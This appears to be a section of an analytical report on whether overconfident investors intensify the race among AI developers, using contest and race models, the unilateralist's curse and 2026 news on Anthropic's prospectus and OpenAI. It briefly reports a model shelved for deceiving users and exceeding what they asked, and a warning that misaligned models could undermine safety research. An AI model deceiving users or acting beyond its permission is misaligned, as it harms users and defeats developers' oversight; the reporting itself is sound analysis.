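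Outside the companies, safety research depends on donors whose wealth may fall at the same time as AI investment. For example, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founders' charitable fund had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety, and many grants went unpaid. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many Anthropic employees who plan to donate hold most of their wealth in the company's shares.

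Slower progress would give the remaining safety researchers more time, but there could be too few of them to finish their work before a dangerous system arrives. Suppose making the system safe takes 600 researcher-years, 100 people are working on it, and the system will arrive in five years. They need six years, so they will finish a year late. If a funding collapse delays the system until year eight and 80 researchers remain, they will finish in 7.5 years, which is soon enough. If only 60 remain, they will need ten years and finish two years late.

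## Whether overconfident funding intensifies the race between AI developers

AI developers are in a race when each spends more or moves faster because rivals might get there first. Optimistic funders can speed up even companies they never invested in, since a developer that raises more money gives its rivals a reason to raise more too. This effect depends on what the funders are too optimistic about, because overrating the prize makes everyone spend more, while overrating their own company can lead to less spending.

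### Spending to win a prize

Economists often model a race as a contest. In a simple version, *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and the losers don't get their money back. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *R*, its expected profit is

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *R*) − *x*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *R* ÷ (*x* + *R*)² = 1. If the firms are all alike, *R* is (*n* − 1) × *x*, and so

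spending per firm = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

With four firms and a prize of 100, each firm spends 18.75 and the total is 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth 25, so it expects a profit of 6.25. If all four wrongly believe that the prize is worth 150, each spends 28.1 and the total is 112.5, which is more than the prize is worth. Each expects to make 9.4 but loses 3.1 on average. Overestimating the prize by 50% raises spending by 50%, however many firms compete.

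Overrating oneself works differently. Let each firm value the prize correctly but think its own money is *a* times as effective as its rivals'. The same reasoning then gives

spending per firm = *V* × *a*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *n* − 1)²

| Firms | How effective each thinks its money is, compared with rivals' | Chance of winning each believes it has | Spending per firm | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
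| 4 | equal | 25% | 18.75 | 75 |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 33% | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 3 times | 50% | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 9 times | 75% | 18.75 | 75 |
| 2 | equal | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 60% | 24 | 48 |
| 2 | 3 times | 75% | 18.75 | 37.5 |

If each firm believes its chance of winning is *p*, the formula simplifies to *V* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A firm therefore expects an extra dollar to help most when it thinks the contest is close, and to help little when it thinks it is far ahead or far behind. A firm with three equal rivals starts with a less than even chance, so more confidence makes the contest look closer and extra effort more worthwhile. With a single equal rival, the chances are already even, so more confidence makes the firm think it is ahead and extra effort less worthwhile.

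Moderate overplacement should therefore increase spending among the half-dozen or so companies that could plausibly lead in AI. It might slightly reduce spending in a two-sided contest, which is how many people see the rivalry between the United States and China.

### When only some firms are overconfident

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution for contestants who value the prize, *V*, differently. If one of the four firms thinks the prize is worth 150 and the others correctly think it is worth 100, the optimist spends 37.2 and each of the others cuts its spending from 18.75 to 14.9. Total spending rises only from 75 to 81.8. The optimist wins 45% of the time, and its true expected profit rises from 6.25 to 8.3 because its rivals spend less.

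This gives shareholders another reason to want an overconfident chief executive, beyond the one Gervais and colleagues identified. But the advantage disappears when every firm has one. If three of the four firms think the prize is worth 150, the fourth, which values it correctly, does best by spending nothing. The other three then spend 33.3 each and only break even on average. Competition can therefore leave a race entirely to companies that overestimate what they will win.

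Sandra Ludwig, Philipp Wichardt and Hanke Wickhorst showed theoretically in *Overconfidence Can Improve an Agent's Relative and Absolute Performance in Contests* (2011) that a moderately overconfident player can do better than an unbiased opponent, and sometimes gains in absolute terms too.

In experiments, people don't back off as the theory says they should. Roman Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 contest experiments found that participants in the typical experiment spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) describes fixed pairs of contestants who competed over 20 rounds. When one of them made an extremely high effort, the other should have nearly given up, but tended to respond with far more effort than was profitable.

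If AI companies behave like these contestants, one overconfident funder could set off much more spending than calculated above. People in experiments play for small sums and may just enjoy winning, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Hyperscalers' boards have more to lose, but their executives see underinvesting as the greater risk, so these companies may not back off either.

### Trading safety for speed

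In the contest model the only waste is money. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the best-known model of an AI race. It works as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus *s*.
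- The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*.
- A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Without one, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (for "enmity") measures how much worse it is to lose.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and points out that giving every team zero after a disaster assumes the disaster hurts all the teams equally, including those that lost the race.

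Consider the version in which teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by *d* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is that disaster becomes more likely by *d* in the 1 ÷ *n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

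or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows and as losing gets worse.

Armstrong and colleagues' teams know the true danger. Underestimated risk enters if they think the chance of disaster is only *k* × (1 − *s*), with *k* below 1. Redoing the calculation gives

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*) − (1 ÷ *k* − 1)

A team that underestimates the danger by a fifth has a *k* of 0.8, which lowers safety by 0.25. The table uses a *μ* of 0.8.

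| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams judge the danger correctly | Chance of disaster if they underestimate it by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 47% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 60% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20% | 45% |

Underestimating the risk of disaster even modestly does so much harm because it makes precautions seem less useful and winning seem more valuable, since a disaster seems less likely to spoil the win. The probabilities come from made-up inputs, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

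Funders' optimism about profits also matters because it raises the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a loser gets half of what the winner gets. If investors raise their estimate of the winner's payoff from 1 to 1.5 but still expect the loser to get 0.5, they expect the loser to get two-thirds less than the winner, so *e* rises to two-thirds. In the two-team example, this raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, even though everyone judges the danger correctly.

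An investor who owns shares in several developers has less reason to care which of them wins, so that investor's *e* is low. Microsoft and Nvidia have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and an ordinary index fund owns shares in nearly every listed competitor. In this model, such investors should want more safety than a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, though they may not ask for it. A windfall clause, a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits, would lower *e* in a similar way.

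Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger can increase as teams learn more about each other. If capabilities are public, the leading team can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by *e* without tempting the second team to overtake it. A team with a tiny lead can therefore choose almost no safety. A leader that overrates its lead will choose more safety, so overplacement can also slow a race in this way.

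The model's main weakness is its assumption that safety only slows a team down. Customers don't want an AI that deceives them, so some safety work helps a company win.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a different problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action happens if any one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, even if they all mean well.

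Suppose releasing a certain AI system would do harm worth −1, and each developer's estimate of its value is right on average but has a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will wrongly think the release is beneficial about 16% of the time. If five developers could each release such a system and their errors are independent, at least one will make this mistake 58% of the time, and with ten developers, 82% of the time. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, except that people other than the developers share the loss. If all five developers are also biased upwards by 0.5, the chance of a harmful release rises from 58% to 84%.

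Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer more to the group. In the example without bias, the danger would fall back to 16% if each of the five developers acted only when its estimate was above about 0.8 instead of above zero. A developer who knows that four competent rivals have declined to release a similar system should treat that as evidence against releasing its own. Overprecise people do this badly because they trust their own estimates too much to learn from other people's restraint.

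The same logic applies to funders. If nine of ten investors refuse to back a project because they think it is too dangerous, the tenth can still fund it. The curse should be weaker when a project needs tens of billions of dollars, since several investors then have to agree. Their errors are probably also correlated. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of several people can veto a release, the most pessimistic of them decides.

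### A model of today's leading developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the reasons developers go fast. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to devote to research, the period would stretch to 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be evidence for them.

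The developers in the model move faster than they would under a common rule because they want to win the prize and because each counts only its own share of the damage that its speed might do. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the resulting gap in catastrophe risk. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

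Gan reaches this result by working backwards. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which for small risks is close to 8.3 percentage points of probability. Impatience and indifference to other people's losses alone would lead a developer to forgo a reduction of at most 0.0075. The rest must be due to the contest, because the model contains no other possible cause.

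But developers who underestimated the danger would race too. If each thought the danger was half its true size, competition less than half as strong would produce the same speed. If they underestimated it about elevenfold, they would go that fast without any competition. Gan's figures are therefore consistent with either fierce competition among well-calibrated companies or milder competition among overconfident ones. Better forecasts of the danger would slow the race only in the second case.

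In the model, one developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed or set penalties. In the model it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

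### How investors push developers

Investors can speed up a race between AI developers by paying for growth, even if they don't demand recklessness. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company is legally required to balance their interests against humanity's. If they do, raising money costs Anthropic more than it would cost a rival without that duty.

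Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, is unusually open about the danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also warns that misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) could undermine the company's safety research, which its models increasingly carry out, and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

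The insurance warning matters for calibration because even a perfectly calibrated investor would accept more danger than is good for everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, so if a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of it. Chakravorti (2026) makes a related complaint in an opinion piece, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, and argues that the public needs its own prospectus.

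Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety, to sound like a normal business. The prospectus might understate the company's caution because it is meant to sell shares, but lawyers also check it, which makes it harder to dismiss as talk.

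The timing of one policy change is weak evidence of financial pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors may have preferred a company that had not promised to pause. But in Gan's model a pause by one company achieves little, which is a reason to drop the promise whatever investors prefer.

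A better test would be how a company acts when safety costs it a quarter's revenue. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, including which computing bills would continue. Anthropic looks able to afford such a delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to pay for compute and infrastructure at the third quarter's rate for about 13 quarters, even without any revenue. Generous funding can thus make caution affordable, but only if the company hasn't already promised the money, and Anthropic's commitments for future computing are several times larger than its cash.

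### Evidence of restraint

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after it published its results on 28 October 2026. The fall reduced its market value by about $500 billion, almost ten times what the company had invested that quarter. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) links the fall to Alphabet's capital spending and negative free cash flow.

Investors had other bad news besides AI spending. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports that revenue was slightly below analysts' forecasts, advertising growth disappointed some analysts, and earnings were $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3.01. Losses on Alphabet's investments in other companies explain 55 cents of that 89-cent gap. The investors who sold were also worried about their money, not about dangerous AI, and might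 have been just as unhappy with an expensive safety programme.

The fall did not visibly change Alphabet's plans either. On the day of the results, its finance chief told investors that capital spending would still "increase significantly" in 2027. A company can keep spending after its share price falls, especially if it can pay from its own profits or borrow. Subhani reports that investors' doubts are also raising borrowing costs, which should eventually have more effect, because a company that needs cash has to pay them.

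In the clearest case of a developer holding back, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. OpenAI was spending heavily and competing closely with Anthropic at the time, so investor pressure evidently doesn't settle every decision.

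OpenAI may have given up less than it seems by cancelling the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so it had new products to sell. A model that deceives its users and acts without permission is also a commercial liability. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will drop a product its tests show to be bad, but weaker evidence that it would give up a profitable one because of a risk to outsiders.

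OpenAI went further in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, called for developers to agree on how smart AI may become and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

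A company could propose this out of self-interest. In the four-firm contest, each firm spends 18.75 and expects a profit of 6.25. If all four agreed to spend only 10, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to 15. Investors should like such an agreement too. It would need enforcement, though, because a firm that secretly raised its spending to about 25 while the others kept to 10 would expect a profit of 20.5. A funder who is sure of backing the winner has less reason to accept the agreement. An investor who thinks a company has a 60% chance of winning, when the true figure is 25%, will see equal limits as a sacrifice.

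### Companies designed to resist their investors

Several leading developers have limited what outside shareholders can decide, though only some of them did so for the sake of safety.

| Company | Who controls the board | Stated or likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | an independent trust and the founders, between them | balancing profit with humanity's benefit |
| OpenAI | a non-profit foundation, which appoints the directors | ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone |
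| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes | letting the founders take a long view |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | keeping the founder in control |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company's performance. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect another three. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes for the three directors elected by shareholders. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Many of Anthropic's strategic business partners own non-voting shares.

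In June 2026 the headline of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, attributed that warning to Harvard Law. Under the structure in the October prospectus, ordinary investors couldn't outvote the founders even if they all agreed, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups own a lot of stock, so their interests partly match those of the shareholders the trust is supposed to restrain.

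The structure also makes it hard for an investor to make the company more cautious. Sharma notes that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At a company this valuable, a stake that large would cost tens of billions of dollars.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because a developer in a race will be tempted to make that argument.

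A board's formal power over an AI developer may not hold in a conflict with investors and staff. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. The investors had no right to reverse this, but their money still mattered. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave. A planned sale of employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was also at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

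Rules that weaken investors give founders more power, which helps only if founders are better calibrated than investors. Public shareholders have lately been more sceptical than founders, as Alphabet's share price shows. Zuckerberg still thinks building too slowly is the greater risk, and no shareholder can remove him for acting on that belief.

### Other reasons to race

Much of the race would exist without overconfident investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders, and its founders were worried about what Google might do with advanced AI. In a 2017 email made public in a lawsuit, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. That fear corresponds to a very high level of enmity (*e*) in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it doesn't depend on expecting a profit.

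Anthropic's founders had their own reason, which *Two Anthropics* summarises as the belief that a developer that cares about safety must compete at the frontier, because otherwise less careful companies will set the standard. This could be correct, but several companies can each believe it about themselves, and if every company thinks it is the most responsible, most of them are wrong. This overplacement about virtue may speed up a race as much as overplacement about skill does.

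Governments' fear of falling behind is another motive for racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), American or Chinese officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains how fear of catastrophe can fail to restrain either side. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally no matter who caused it, each side faces the same harm from it whether it moves first or second, so only the fear of coming second affects its choice.

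That conclusion holds only if one's own speed adds little to the danger, and other researchers dispute it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of racing may overestimate what a country gains from it, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) weighs the winner's advantage against a 15% risk of catastrophe and finds that self-interest could lead countries to stop.

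In a simplified calculation, the decision to race depends heavily on the estimated risk of catastrophe. If racing raises a country's chance of winning by 50 percentage points and adds a 15% chance of catastrophe, it is worthwhile only when the benefit of winning is more than 30% as large as the harm from a catastrophe. A government that puts the added risk at 5% would race if the benefit were more than 10% as large. Officials can underestimate the risk even if venture capitalists don't influence them.

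These motives explain why people want to race, but racing also takes money. By 2019, OpenAI's founders had held much the same fears for years, but donations could not cover the computing power the organization thought it needed, so it set up a profit-making arm. Investors with lower expectations might have provided less, and OpenAI would have had to move more slowly or find a richer patron. Alphabet and Meta could have kept funding their own research either way. Overconfident funding therefore probably affects independent developers most, and through them the hyperscalers that are trying not to fall behind.
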